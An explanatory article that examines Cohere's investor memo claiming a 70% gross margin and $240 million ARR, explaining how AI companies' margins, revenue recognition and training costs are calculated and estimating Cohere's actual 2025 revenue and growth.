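# Cohere's 70 percent gross margin and 2025 growth compared with OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers

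## Cohere and the figures it gave investors

Cohere is a Canadian company that builds large language models (AI systems that read and write text) and sells them to businesses and governments. Former Google researchers founded it in Toronto in 2019, and co-founder Aidan Gomez is chief executive. Its backers include Nvidia, AMD and Salesforce's venture arm. By early 2026 it was valued at roughly $7 billion, which was high for a Canadian start-up but a small fraction of OpenAI's or Anthropic's valuation.

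Cohere has no consumer app comparable to OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere tells investors its revenues have hit US$240M rate*, its customers are mostly large companies in regulated industries and, increasingly, government departments. The Royal Bank of Canada is a customer. Such buyers often hold records that they cannot freely send to another company's servers, and Cohere tells them they can use its products without doing so.

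Cohere's documentation divides the models by job. Command generates text and can chat, answer questions from documents and operate other software. Embed turns passages into lists of numbers that are similar when the passages have similar meanings, so a search can match on meaning even where the wording differs. Rerank moves the most relevant search results to the top. Cohere also sells two finished applications built on these models, Compass and North. Cohere's *Turn possibility into production* presents Compass as a search system for a company's scattered files. North is a platform for agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps and use other programs to do it. An employee can use North to question the documents in the company's SharePoint or Google Drive, draft a report from them, or build an automated routine. *Cohere's $240M year sets stage for IPO* (Bellan, 2026)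 dates North's launch to the summer of 2025, so the 2025 figures include about half a year of it.

Customers can send requests to servers that Cohere runs and shares among its users. They can also pay for isolated machines through Cohere's Model Vault service, which hosts open models from other developers, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, as well as Cohere's own. Or they can install North on their own premises, cut off from the internet if they like. They then pay most of the computing bill themselves, which matters a good deal to Cohere's margin.

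### The February 2026 memo

In February 2026, CNBC reported on a memo that Cohere had written to its investors that month. Cohere said it had reached about $240 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force on a given date, against a target of $200 million. It had grown by more than 50% quarter over quarter "throughout 2025". Growth of 50% a quarter multiplies a figure about fivefold over four quarters. Its gross margins, the share of revenue left after the costs of delivering the product, had averaged around 70% for the year, "expanding by 25 basis points year-over-year".

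According to CNBC, Cohere also wrote in the memo that its sales pipeline was growing in regulated sectors and that a "capital-efficient model" set it apart from its rivals. For 2026, it promised expansion in Europe, further work on North and another year of "rapid growth".

All public information about the memo comes from that one CNBC report. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* and Hemmadi's article for The Logic, both Canadian, took their figures from it, and Cohere declined to comment to either outlet. CNBC's wording leaves unclear whether the 50% growth was in ARR or revenue; Hemmadi took it to mean sales. It also gives no date in 2025 for the $240 million, though the end of the year is the natural reading.

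Cohere is still private and has published no accounts against which anyone could check these figures, so how far to trust the memo is a matter of judgement. Outright invention seems unlikely, because misstating results to one's own shareholders is a serious legal risk. Selective reporting seems more plausible, since Cohere chose which measures to include. It sent the memo a few months after Gomez had said in public that he hoped to list the shares "soon", though Rieger (2026) reports in *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* that in November 2026 he was calling the timing of a listing uncertain.

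Cohere has also grown since the memo. It has made four acquisitions, all in Europe, and the AI firm Aleph Alpha has merged with it. In October 2026 it completed the first part of a financing round that aims to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that, according to the announcement, ARR rose more than 165% in the year to the end of September and Cohere had 300 customers. Neither figure is a margin, so the 70% from February remains the one to examine.

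### The terms, on one small contract

An imaginary supplier with one model and one customer is enough to explain the vocabulary.

Training is the computation that produces the model. The supplier pays for it, say $5 million, before the model earns anything. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost rises with use. At one cent an answer, a million answers cost $10,000.

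On 1 October the customer signs a one-year contract for $1.2 million. From that day the supplier's ARR is $1.2 million. Revenue is what the supplier has earned by actually delivering the service, and by 31 December it has delivered three months of it, worth $300,000. Both numbers are correct, they describe the same contract, and one is four times the other. (There is also the run rate, which takes a recent month's revenue and multiplies it up to a full year. Here that is $100,000 times twelve, so it agrees with ARR. It can stray from ARR when customers pay by use and a month happens to be busy.)

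Cost of revenue is what a company counts as the cost of delivering what it sold. Suppose that inference and customer support for those three months cost $90,000, on revenue of $300,000. Subtracting that cost from revenue leaves a gross profit of $210,000, which is a gross margin of 70%. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so one basis point of margin on that revenue is worth $30.

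The 70% gross margin excludes the $5 million spent on training, because AI companies generally book training as research rather than as a cost of revenue. This supplier can therefore report that margin for a year in which it lost about $4.8 million.

### A flat margin

Twenty-five basis points are a quarter of one percentage point, so if Cohere's gross margin was 70% in 2025, it was 69.75% in 2024. On the small contract above, the improvement would be worth $750.

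"Expanding" overstates the change in Cohere's gross margin, which was practically unchanged from 2024. The reported increase of 25 basis points is smaller than the rounding in "around 70%", since anything from 69.5% to 70.5% rounds to 70%, a span of 100 basis points. The increase is a quarter of a percentage point; a rise of 25 percentage points would have put the 2024 margin at 45% and suggested rapidly falling costs, which the memo does not support.

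That is still informative, because Cohere was growing fast at the time. When revenue multiplies and the gross margin barely changes, delivery costs multiply by almost the same factor. For example, if a hypothetical company's revenue rises from $50 million to $150 million while its margin goes from 69.75% to 70%, its delivery costs rise from about $15.1 million to $45 million. Cohere's figures offer investors some reassurance, since they show no sacrifice of margin to discounts or computing bills in order to grow. But they also show no sign that Cohere's delivery costs per dollar of sales fall as it gets bigger, as people usually hope when a software company grows. In its memo, Cohere told investors that it was scaling its computing "proportionally to customer demand", which is consistent with a flat margin.

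### Why 70% drew attention

Ordinary business software earns gross margins of roughly 70 to 80%, because serving one more user costs the seller little beyond some hosting and support. With a language model, every answer takes fresh computation on expensive chips, so a customer who asks twice as much costs about twice as much to serve. Press reports put 2025 gross margins at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, well below the software range. Cohere sold the same general kind of product but reported a margin at the lower edge of that range.

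Investors were also looking for a figure like this. In October 2025 Gomez had argued that they would welcome a "pure play AI investment opportunity", a share whose value depends on AI alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic were considering listings too. To value such a share, investors mainly want to know whether the business will come to resemble a software company, which keeps most of the money from each sale, or a utility, which spends much of its income on facilities and power. Cohere's 70% margin is limited evidence that it will resemble a software company.

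Cohere is much smaller than its main rivals. CNBC compared the memo with OpenAI's claim of more than a million business customers and Anthropic's claim of more than 300,000. Customer counts are a crude measure of size, because a national bank and a three-person design studio each count as one. Still, a high margin on a small revenue base yields a modest gross profit, and training a model does not cost less because the company is smaller.

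### What Cohere has not disclosed

Four things that an ordinary set of accounts would contain are missing from the memo as CNBC reported it.

- Recognised revenue, the amount Cohere actually earned over 2025. For a company growing this quickly it must be well below $240 million, because contracts signed late in the year add their full yearly value to ARR and only a few weeks' worth to revenue. It is tempting to take 70% of $240 million and announce a gross profit of $168 million. That applies a margin on one quantity to a different and larger one.
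- Operating profit or loss, which is what remains after training, research, sales and administration. The best public hint is a remark that BetaKit reports from October 2025, when Gomez said he was aiming for profitability by 2029. A chief executive whose company already made money would hardly put it that way, so the 70% very probably sat on top of an overall loss. Nothing indicates how large the loss was.
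- Cash spent. A company can pay for chips, or for computing capacity reserved in advance, long before the expense shows up in its profits. The amounts may become large. Under the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere has undertaken to commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. That is about US$1.2 billion, or five times the ARR in the memo.
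- The definition of gross margin. Cohere decides which costs count as delivery, and CNBC's report does not include its rule. Even the word "averaged" leaves room.

If a company's revenue grows 50% each quarter, from $10 million to $15 million, $22.5 million and $33.75 million, while its margin falls from 76% to 72%, 68% and 64%, the simple average of the four margins is 70%. The margin on the whole year's revenue is about 68%, because the quarters with lower margins have more revenue. The gap of about 200 basis points comes entirely from the method of averaging and is eight times the improvement that Cohere reported. It is unknown whether Cohere's quarters followed a similar pattern.

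Government investment has not so far made the missing figures public. The Canadian government is to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere in stages, with regular reporting on the company's commitments, including jobs and investment in Canada. Those reports are different from reports on profits. McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*, found that opposition politicians wanted to know what stake the country would own, and that the state corporation that had negotiated the purchase declined to disclose even the terms. Anthropic, by contrast, had to publish a prospectus to list its shares in November 2026. The comparison is therefore uneven, because Anthropic's figures come from a detailed public filing, while only Cohere knows what went into its percentage.

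## How an AI company's gross margin is calculated

Nearly all the difficulty in calculating gross margin is in deciding what belongs in cost of revenue. Software companies usually divide their running costs into cost of revenue, research and development, sales and marketing, and general administration. Only cost of revenue reduces gross margin. If a company reclassifies $10 of spending from cost of revenue to marketing, its gross profit rises by $10 and its overall loss stays the same.

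AI companies have more room for such choices than most companies because much of their spending goes on computing, which serves several purposes. The same chips can be used to serve customers and to train new models, so the company has to decide how to divide the bill. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from leaked accounts that OpenAI split its 2025 bill from Microsoft among all four headings, with about 62% under research and 35% under cost of revenue. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, makes the general point that managers decide how to classify costs before any reader sees the accounts.

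### Where each cost can go

Take an invented company with $100 of revenue. It spends $30 on inference for paying customers, $15 on inference for people who use a free version, $10 on support and installation staff, and $40 on training. That comes to $95, so the company keeps $5. (It has no offices or sales staff, which makes it unusual but easier to follow.)

**Inference for paying customers** is a cost of revenue under any interpretation, because the answers are what the customer buys. If the company counts only this cost, its gross margin is 70%. Booking it as marketing or research would raise the margin to 100%, but an auditor would object. Companies have some discretion in borderline cases. They might book trial credits for a prospective customer as marketing, or the cost of traffic used to test a new model as research.

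**Inference for free users** is harder to classify. If the company counts the $15 as cost of revenue, its gross margin falls from 70% to 55%. If it counts the $15 as marketing or research, the margin stays at 70%. The argument for marketing is that free users bring in no revenue, and their usage is like a free sample that persuades some of them to subscribe. A company that learns from their conversations could argue that part of the cost is research. The argument for cost of revenue is that the free version is a product the company has to deliver every day. Once the free version shows advertisements, free users do bring in revenue, and it becomes difficult to classify the cost of answering them as anything else.

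The choice matters a lot for a consumer service. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million subscribe, according to TechSpot. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, calculates from press reports that OpenAI used 40 to 50% of its 2025 inference computing on free users. The choice should matter much less for Cohere, which sells to organisations.

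**Support and installation staff** cost the invented company $10. Counting that $10 as a cost of revenue lowers the gross margin from 70% to 60%, while counting it as marketing or research leaves the margin at 70%. The natural dividing line is when the customer signs the contract. An engineer who sets up a demonstration to win a customer is doing sales work, while one who keeps the system running after the contract is signed is delivering what the customer bought. But an engineer who adapts a model for one bank and then adds the improvement to the product for all customers has also done some research.

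Sevilla and colleagues left support staff out of their estimate of OpenAI's gross margin. They acknowledge that such staff belong in the calculation, but expect their cost to be small compared with computing costs. Leaving them out is reasonable for ChatGPT, but would be riskier for a supplier that installs software inside banks and ministries, where engineers may spend weeks on a single customer and the customer may be paying for the chips.

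**Hosting** means the storage, networks and ordinary servers around the model. A company would normally count hosting for its live service as cost of revenue and hosting for its researchers' machines as research. In the invented company, the $30 of paid inference includes hosting. If hosting made up $3 of that and the company moved it to research or marketing, the gross margin would rise from 70% to 73%. The effect is about the same size in the Epoch AI study, where adding $200 million of servers and networking to $4.1 billion of inference, on revenue of $6.1 billion, lowers the margin from 33% to about 30%.

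**Training** is the largest item. It is usually classified as research, so it doesn't affect gross margin. If the company counted its $40 of training as a cost of revenue instead, its gross margin would drop by 40 percentage points.

Put together, these choices give the following results for a single year of a single business.

| Costs subtracted from $100 of revenue | Share left | Usual name |
|---|---:|---|
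| Paid inference | 70% | Compute margin |
| Paid inference, support | 60% | Gross margin, with free use booked as marketing |
| Paid and free inference | 55% | Gross margin, with support booked elsewhere |
| Paid and free inference, support | 45% | Gross margin, with all delivery costs counted |
| Paid and free inference, training | 15% | Revenue left after all computing |
| Paid and free inference, support, training | 5% | None in common use |

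A company could publish any of the first four as its gross margin if its auditors agreed. It may not need the auditors' approval to use one in a memo to investors.

### Which margins can be compared

Compute margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting only the computing cost of serving paying users. It is useful for judging whether a company charges its customers more than their answers cost. Gross margin normally subtracts more costs, so comparing one company's compute margin with another's gross margin favors the first company. In the table, compute margin is up to 25 percentage points higher than gross margin for the same business.

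A fair comparison includes the same costs for both companies, and which costs to include depends on what the reader wants to know. To find out what it costs to serve a paying customer, one can compare a business supplier's gross margin with a consumer company's compute margin, after allowing for support staff. To find out how much of each dollar of revenue is available for research, one also has to subtract the cost of free inference from the consumer company's figure, because the company has spent that money. Cohere's 70% may be a full gross margin that accounts for support and installation, which would be a strong result. It may also be close to a compute margin, in which case the full gross margin would be lower.

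Revenue left after all computing costs is a third measure, and it isn't comparable with the other two. It subtracts the cost of computing for training and experiments, so it changes with the research schedule as well as with the cost of serving customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The remaining 52% should not be read as a gross margin. The research firm Sacra warns against that reading of Anthropic's third-quarter figures, because the expense covers more than serving customers. The gross margin could be higher than 52%, because it would exclude training costs, or lower, if it included support staff and other delivery costs.

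Two Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026 show how much the measures can differ. Epoch AI has tabulated their spending from the listing documents. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and spent $9 million on inference, leaving 67% of revenue. In the first nine months of the year, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and spent $38 million on inference, leaving 28%. Z.ai also spent $183 million on computing for research, and MiniMax spent $142 million. Including research, Z.ai spent about $7 on computing for every dollar of revenue, and MiniMax about $3.40. Z.ai was in the worse position overall despite its better margin on inference, mainly because it had so little revenue relative to its research spending.

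### Sales through a cloud partner

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other developers' models through their cloud services and keep part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model this way, the cloud provider keeps $20, and the developer spends $40 on computing. The developer has $40 left for everything else, but its gross margin can be any of three figures, depending on how it accounts for the sale.

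| Treatment of the partner's $20 | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In revenue, then booked as marketing | $100 | $40 | $60 | 60% |
| Left out of revenue | $80 | $40 | $40 | 50% |
| In revenue, then booked as cost of revenue | $100 | $60 | $40 | 40% |

Accountants call it gross reporting when the developer books the full $100 as revenue and net reporting when it books only its own $80. "Gross" in this sense is unrelated to gross margin. The bottom two rows have the same gross profit in dollars, and their percentages differ only because the developer divides that profit by $80 in one case and $100 in the other.

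A company must report revenue gross if it is the principal in the sale, meaning the party that provides the service to the customer, and net if it is an agent that helps someone else provide it. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says the distinction depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. This can be hard to determine when a model is sold on a cloud marketplace, because the developer made the model and can withdraw it, while the cloud partner may bill the customer, run the machines and handle complaints. McKenna says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on what they argue to the regulator.

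The two largest developers reached different conclusions. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that Anthropic books the full price and counts the partners' share as a sales and marketing expense, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider of what Microsoft sells and books only OpenAI's share. It adds that US accounting rules permit both. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms that Anthropic kept gross reporting in its October prospectus. Anthropic's treatment therefore gives 60% in the example, the highest of the three.

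For a whole company, the distortion is smaller than in the example because many sales involve no partner. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would reduce its revenue by about 6 to 10%. If a company with a 50% gross margin booked partner fees worth 8% of its revenue as marketing, switching to net reporting would lower its margin by about four points, to 46%.

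Net reporting can also raise the margin. In the example, the developer paid for the computing. If the partner instead runs the model on its own machines, pays for the computing and sends the developer $20 of each $100 sale, a developer that reports net has $20 of revenue and almost no cost of revenue. Its gross margin on that sale is close to 100%. Patience puts OpenAI's cut of sales through a cloud partner at roughly 20 cents on the dollar. A very high margin may therefore mean that a company runs its models cheaply, or that a partner runs them and pays for the computing.

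A partner can also be owed a share of revenue from sales it did not bring in. OpenAI has agreed to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, which press reports put at about 20%. Sevilla and colleagues say that normal accounting would count this payment as a cost of revenue, but they leave it out of their estimate because they see it as a division of profits between two companies rather than a cost of running a model. Leaving it out is sensible in a study of AI economics in general, but it would be wrong for someone buying OpenAI's shares, because including the payment would lower the estimated gross margin from about 30% to about 10%.

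### The argument over training

The usual argument for leaving training out of gross margin is that the measure is supposed to show whether each sale covers its own costs, and a developer does not have to train anything to serve one more customer. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates this by comparing two companies that lost a lot of money. Amazon in its early years might pay $7 or $8 for a CD and sell it for $9.95, so it made money on each sale but lost money overall because it was expanding. MoviePass, a cinema subscription service, charged $9.95 a month and typically paid more than that for each customer's tickets. Growth could make Amazon profitable, but it increased MoviePass's losses. Including training in the cost of revenue would make it harder to tell which of the two an AI company resembles.

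Training costs are also a poor match for the same year's sales, because a model may earn most of its money the year after it is trained. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued roughly that each model repays its own development, and that their companies lose money because the next model costs so much more. For example, a model might cost $1 billion to train and earn $2 billion the following year, after inference costs. If the company spends $5 billion on a successor that year, it reports a loss of $3 billion, even though the first model earned twice what it cost to train.

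*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains this in terms of computing capacity. A company with a 50% gross margin can use half its computing to serve customers, and their payments will also cover the other half, which it uses for research. If the company needs three times as much computing next year, and wants to spend as much on research this year as it will on serving customers next year, research alone would need half of next year's computing, or 1.5 times the company's entire current capacity. On this account, the losses come from growth and should end when computing stops growing so fast.

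The opposing view is that models lose their value within months, so a developer has to keep training new ones just to retain its customers. Training would then be more like restocking a shop than building one. The main evidence is the Epoch AI study, which estimates what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025.

Sevilla and colleagues first published the study in January. In the current version, dated 6 March 2026, they raised their estimate of inference costs and stopped counting the computing for free users as marketing. They now put OpenAI's gross margin in that period at about 30%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 45%. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of roughly $2 billion. The $4 billion includes free users, so this margin is calculated in the same way as the invented company's 55%. Counting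 the computing for free users as marketing would raise OpenAI's margin to about 60%. After subtracting staff, marketing and administration costs as well, they find that OpenAI roughly breaks even before any research costs.

The paper then compares the $2 billion in gross profit with the cost of developing GPT-5. Research spending can't be cleanly assigned to a single model, so the paper uses a deliberately narrow window, the four months between the release of an earlier model, o3, and the release of GPT-5. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in those months. At GPT-5's rate of gross profit, OpenAI would have needed about ten months to earn that back, or somewhat less if sales kept growing. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, after four. The paper compares such models to infrastructure that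 wears out quickly, because a company has to extract their value before a rival or a successor makes them obsolete.

This calculation relies on press reports and assumptions because OpenAI's accounts were not available. The analysis also discloses that Epoch AI has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The $5 billion covers salaries and data as well as computing, and some of it will benefit later models. But the conclusion is fairly robust. Computing made up $8.3 billion of the roughly $15 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. If the proportion was the same in those four months, research computing alone cost about $2.9 billion, still more than the gross profit. The comparison improves somewhat if GPT-5.2 is treated as an extension of the same model. Estimated gross profit then reaches about $4 billion by early March 2026, against more than $7 billion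 of development costs, and the analysis suggests that three more months might close the gap.

The dispute is therefore largely about how long a model keeps bringing in revenue. The invented company keeps $45 of its $100 in annual revenue before training costs, so its gross margin is 45% however long its model lasts. If the model, which costs $40 to train, sells for four years before it needs replacing, training costs $10 a year and the company keeps $35. If the model lasts one year, the company keeps $5. If it lasts six months, the company has to train two models a year and loses $35.

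For the frontier labs, the case for treating training as a recurring cost is stronger so far. Even the LessWrong calculation largely supports it, because half the computing still goes to research after growth has slowed. At a 50% margin, that research uses up the entire gross profit and leaves nothing for salaries. Investors should therefore expect training costs to recur every year and probably grow. This doesn't justify including training in cost of revenue, where it would hide the difference between Amazon and MoviePass.

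A company that sells to businesses may be able to use each model for longer. A bank that has spent months testing a model against its own rules has a reason to keep it after a better one appears, and Sevilla and colleagues expect business customers to be less likely to switch than consumer subscribers. They do not estimate how much longer a model lasts with business customers, and for a company like Cohere, a difference of a year or two could matter more than several points of gross margin.

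## What Cohere's growth figures mean

How much a 70% margin can pay for depends on revenue, which Cohere has not published. The public record consists of a few ARR figures from 2024 to 2026, some from Cohere and others from unnamed people or outside analysts. These are good enough to test the growth claim in the February memo and to roughly estimate Cohere's 2025 revenue.

### ARR from March 2024 to December 2025

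*Cohere at $150M ARR*, Asplund's note for the research firm Sacra, estimates Cohere's ARR at $22 million in March 2024 and $62 million at the end of that year. The Information's *Cohere Boosts Revenue Pace to $70 Million on Overseas Growth* gives $70 million for the start of 2025, more than triple the March 2024 level. The two sources' figures are fairly close for March 2024 but differ by $8 million for the following winter.

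In May 2025 Cohere told Reuters that its annualized revenue had doubled since the beginning of the year. *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus* (Wang, 2025) attributes the dollar figure, $100 million, to one person familiar with the matter. Three months later, BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation* still described Cohere as having "recently crossed" $100 million. On 20 October, while announcing a sale of employees' shares, Cohere itself put annualized revenue at $150 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere to Offer Secondary Sale of Employee Shares* (2025). The last figure for the year is the $240 million in the memo.

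| Date | ARR or annualized revenue | Reported by | Origin of the figure |
|---|---:|---|---|
| March 2024 | $22 million | Asplund | Analyst's estimate |
| End of 2024 | $62 million | Asplund | Analyst's estimate |
| Start of 2025 | $70 million | The Information | Unnamed |
| May 2025 | $100 million | Wang | One unnamed person |
| 20 October 2025 | $150 million | Bloomberg Law | Cohere |
| End of 2025 | $240 million | CNBC | Cohere's memo |

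These figures may not all measure the same thing. Wang called the $100 million annualized revenue, while Capital Brief called it annual recurring revenue (ARR). A large contract signed late in December raises ARR immediately but hardly changes annualized revenue based on that month. Two people at Cohere could therefore correctly give different figures for the same date, which may explain some of the disagreement about January 2025. Round numbers like $100 million also tend to be milestones, so the actual figure that day may have been somewhat higher.

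### The claim of 50% a quarter

Four quarters of 50% growth multiply ARR by 5.06, so Cohere would have had to start 2025 at $47.4 million or less to finish it at $240 million. All the available starting figures are higher.

| ARR at the start of 2025 | Basis | Average quarterly growth to $240 million |
|---:|---|---:|
| $47.4 million | Needed for the claim | 50% |
| $50 million | Cohere's statement that it had doubled, with $100 million in May | 48% |
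| $62 million | Asplund | 40% |
| $70 million | The Information | 36% |

A starting ARR of $50 million comes close to fitting the claim, which holds for all four quarters taken together if "doubled" meant multiplied by 2.1. But the other two starting figures are hard to reconcile with the doubling. ARR would have reached $124 million by May if it had doubled from $62 million, or $140 million if it had doubled from $70 million, yet Cohere had "recently crossed" $100 million in August.

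Cohere may instead have compared only its four quarter-end figures for 2025, which give three growth rates: March to June, June to September and September to December. In that case, growth above 50% requires ARR of at most $71 million at the end of March, and the claim does not cover growth between January and March.

The later figures only just fit this reading. Working backwards from $240 million gives an ARR below $160 million at the end of September and below $107 million at the end of June. If ARR reached $100 million in May and did not fall afterwards, it was between $100 million and $107 million at the end of June. Another 50% growth puts it between $150 million and $160 million at the end of September, consistent with Cohere's announcement of $150 million three weeks later.

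The weakest part of this account is the spring, when ARR would have had to jump by at least 40% between the end of March and the middle of May, then barely change until July. That pattern is less odd for a company that sells large contracts to banks and manufacturers than for one with thousands of small subscribers, since a single $10 million contract adds ten percentage points to growth when ARR is $100 million.

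The evidence favours growth above 50% in three quarters of 2025 rather than all four. If so, first-quarter growth was much slower: at most about 15% starting from Asplund's figure of $62 million, and close to zero starting from The Information's $70 million. "Throughout 2025" would then be an overstatement. Cohere's own records may show a lower January figure than outsiders have reported, which would support the claim of four quarters above 50%.

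The 50% could also refer to recognised revenue, which follows ARR with a delay and smooths out its jumps. But if ARR moved in straight lines between the reported points, quarterly revenue grew by only about 30 to 45%.

Cohere's own forecast also points to slower growth. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere projects over US$200M in annualized revenue by year-end*, relayed a report that the company was giving investors that forecast while raising money in July. Growing from $100 million at the end of June to $200 million by year-end takes 41% a quarter, whereas 50% a quarter would lead to $225 million. This is weak evidence, because companies like to give investors forecasts they expect to beat.

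Measuring growth over a longer period avoids the argument about January. ARR grew almost elevenfold in seven quarters, from $22 million in March 2024 to $240 million at the end of 2025, an average of 41% a quarter. That average is probably the fairest single description of Cohere's growth over the period. It is lower than the rate Cohere gave investors but still very fast, since ARR growing at that rate roughly quadruples in a year.

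Much of the growth came from outside the United States. Asplund reports that the US share of revenue fell from about 85% to about 55% in under a year, as Cohere expanded through companies such as Fujitsu in Japan and LG in South Korea. If the first share applied to the $62 million and the second to the $150 million, annualized revenue outside the US rose from $9 million to $68 million, which is about two thirds of the total increase. (The dates for those shares are approximate, so this is a rough split.)

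### Revenue earned in 2025

A year's revenue is roughly the average ARR over that year, and the reported figures are enough to estimate Cohere's average for 2025. The calculation below starts from Asplund's $62 million, puts ARR at $100 million on 15 May, and assumes linear growth between reported figures.

| Part of 2025 | ARR, start to end | Average ARR | Share of the year | Revenue earned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
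| 1 January to 15 May | $62 million to $100 million | $81 million | 37% | $30 million |
| 15 May to 20 October | $100 million to $150 million | $125 million | 43% | $54 million |
| 20 October to 31 December | $150 million to $240 million | $195 million | 20% | $39 million |
| Whole year | | | | $123 million |

Cohere's 2025 revenue was probably around $120 million, about half its year-end ARR. The disputed January figure, $50 million or $70 million, changes this estimate by only about $2 million. The timing of new contracts matters much more. Revenue would be about $96 million if all the growth in each period came on the last day, and about $150 million if it all came on the first. Actual revenue should fall well inside that range.

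Much of the gap between ARR and revenue comes from the last ten weeks of the year. Cohere added $90 million of ARR after 20 October, more than a third of the year-end total. Assuming ARR grew in a straight line, those additions brought in only about $9 million of revenue by year-end.

Even the outer limits assume that Cohere earns its contract value evenly over time, which may not hold because of how it sells. A customer can sign months before the software is running on its machines, so ARR may rise well before revenue does. Licences can have the opposite effect. Asplund describes Cohere as charging licence fees under multi-year contracts for software on customers' own premises. Accounting rules can require a seller to book much of the value of such a licence when the customer receives it. A three-year licence at $1 million a year adds $1 million to ARR, but could add close to $3 million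 to revenue in its first year. Many such licences would push Cohere's 2025 revenue above the estimate and make its revenue less steady than "recurring" suggests.

At a 70% gross margin, Cohere's estimated 2025 revenue of $123 million yields a gross profit of about $86 million. The company also looks more expensive when its valuation is compared with revenue instead of ARR. Asplund divides the September 2025 valuation of $7 billion by the $150 million of ARR and gets a multiple of 46.7. Dividing by estimated 2025 revenue gives a multiple of about 57.

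### Growth since the memo

When Cohere announced its funding round in October 2026, it said ARR had risen by more than 165% in the year to the end of September. A rise of 165% multiplies the starting value by 2.65. If ARR was $150 million in September 2025, it was about $398 million a year later. If it was $160 million, the highest figure consistent with the memo's growth claim, it reached $424 million. A reasonable estimate is therefore $400 million or slightly more. This estimate depends on the autumn 2025 figure, which Cohere announced on 20 October and may not have calculated as of 30 September.

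Raising ARR from $240 million to $398 million in three quarters requires average growth of 18% a quarter, and reaching $424 million requires 21%. Cohere's growth has slowed to less than half the memo's rate of 50% a quarter, though it still roughly doubles ARR in a year. If Cohere had kept growing by 50% a quarter, ARR would have passed $800 million by September.

Most of this slowdown doesn't show in the 165% figure because that figure includes the last quarter of 2025, a very strong one that investors already knew about from the memo. On the $150 million base, ARR rose by $248 million in twelve months. About $90 million of that came in the final quarter of 2025, and the other $158 million came in the first three quarters of 2026, an average of about $53 million a quarter. That average is slightly higher than the one for 2025 as a whole.

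Some of the contrast may be seasonal. Large organisations often sign contracts in the last weeks of the year, before their budgets lapse, so January-to-September figures leave out what may be Cohere's best quarter. Comparing full years avoids this problem and still shows slower growth. Sacra's *Cohere* puts growth at 287% for calendar 2025, against the 165% for the year to September 2026.

Acquisitions could have raised the 2026 figure, since buying a company brings in its contracts, but Aleph Alpha can't have contributed much. Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, reports that the two companies signed their merger agreement on 16 September and still needed regulatory approval, so the merger had very probably not closed two weeks later. Aleph Alpha's revenue was also small. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese finance site's notice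 of the deal, puts it below €1 million in 2023. The source is weak and the figure is old, but even ten times that revenue would be under 3% of Cohere's ARR.

The four European companies that Cohere bought are harder to adjust for, because it is not clear how much revenue they had or whether Cohere counted it. If Cohere did count it, each $10 million of acquired ARR would lower the estimated growth of its existing business by about one percentage point a quarter, so $50 million would reduce quarterly growth from 18% to about 13%.

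Sacra attributes the growth to new customers and larger contracts following the launch of North. *Cohere正在推进一轮大规模融资，估值超200亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Cohere's chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, credited security and how efficiently Cohere's AI runs, at a time when customers were worried about rising computing costs and AI-assisted hacking. The two explanations are compatible, but neither shows how much of the growth came from new customers and how much from existing ones, which the customer count should help to show.

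### Three hundred customers

Cohere also announced that it had 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier, Dina reports. That implies it had 15 customers in the autumn of 2025.

Fifteen is too low to be the total number of customers paying Cohere at the time. In September 2025 Cohere (2025) named Dell, the Royal Bank of Canada, Bell, LG CNS, Fujitsu and SAP as partners and added that AMD's teams would use North. Wang had listed Oracle and Notion as customers in May. Those nine companies would make up most of the 15, even if one or two were resellers, and Cohere was also selling to governments. Sacra also describes a pay-as-you-go plan that lets software developers use the models without negotiating a contract. An established model supplier would normally have many more of these accounts than the six left in the total.

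The average contract sizes look strange too. With $150 million of ARR, 15 customers would have been paying an average of $10 million a year each. With about $400 million, 300 customers pay an average of $1.3 million. If these figures are taken literally, ARR per customer fell by 87% in a year, which is an extreme drop even for a company moving from a few very large buyers to many medium-sized ones.

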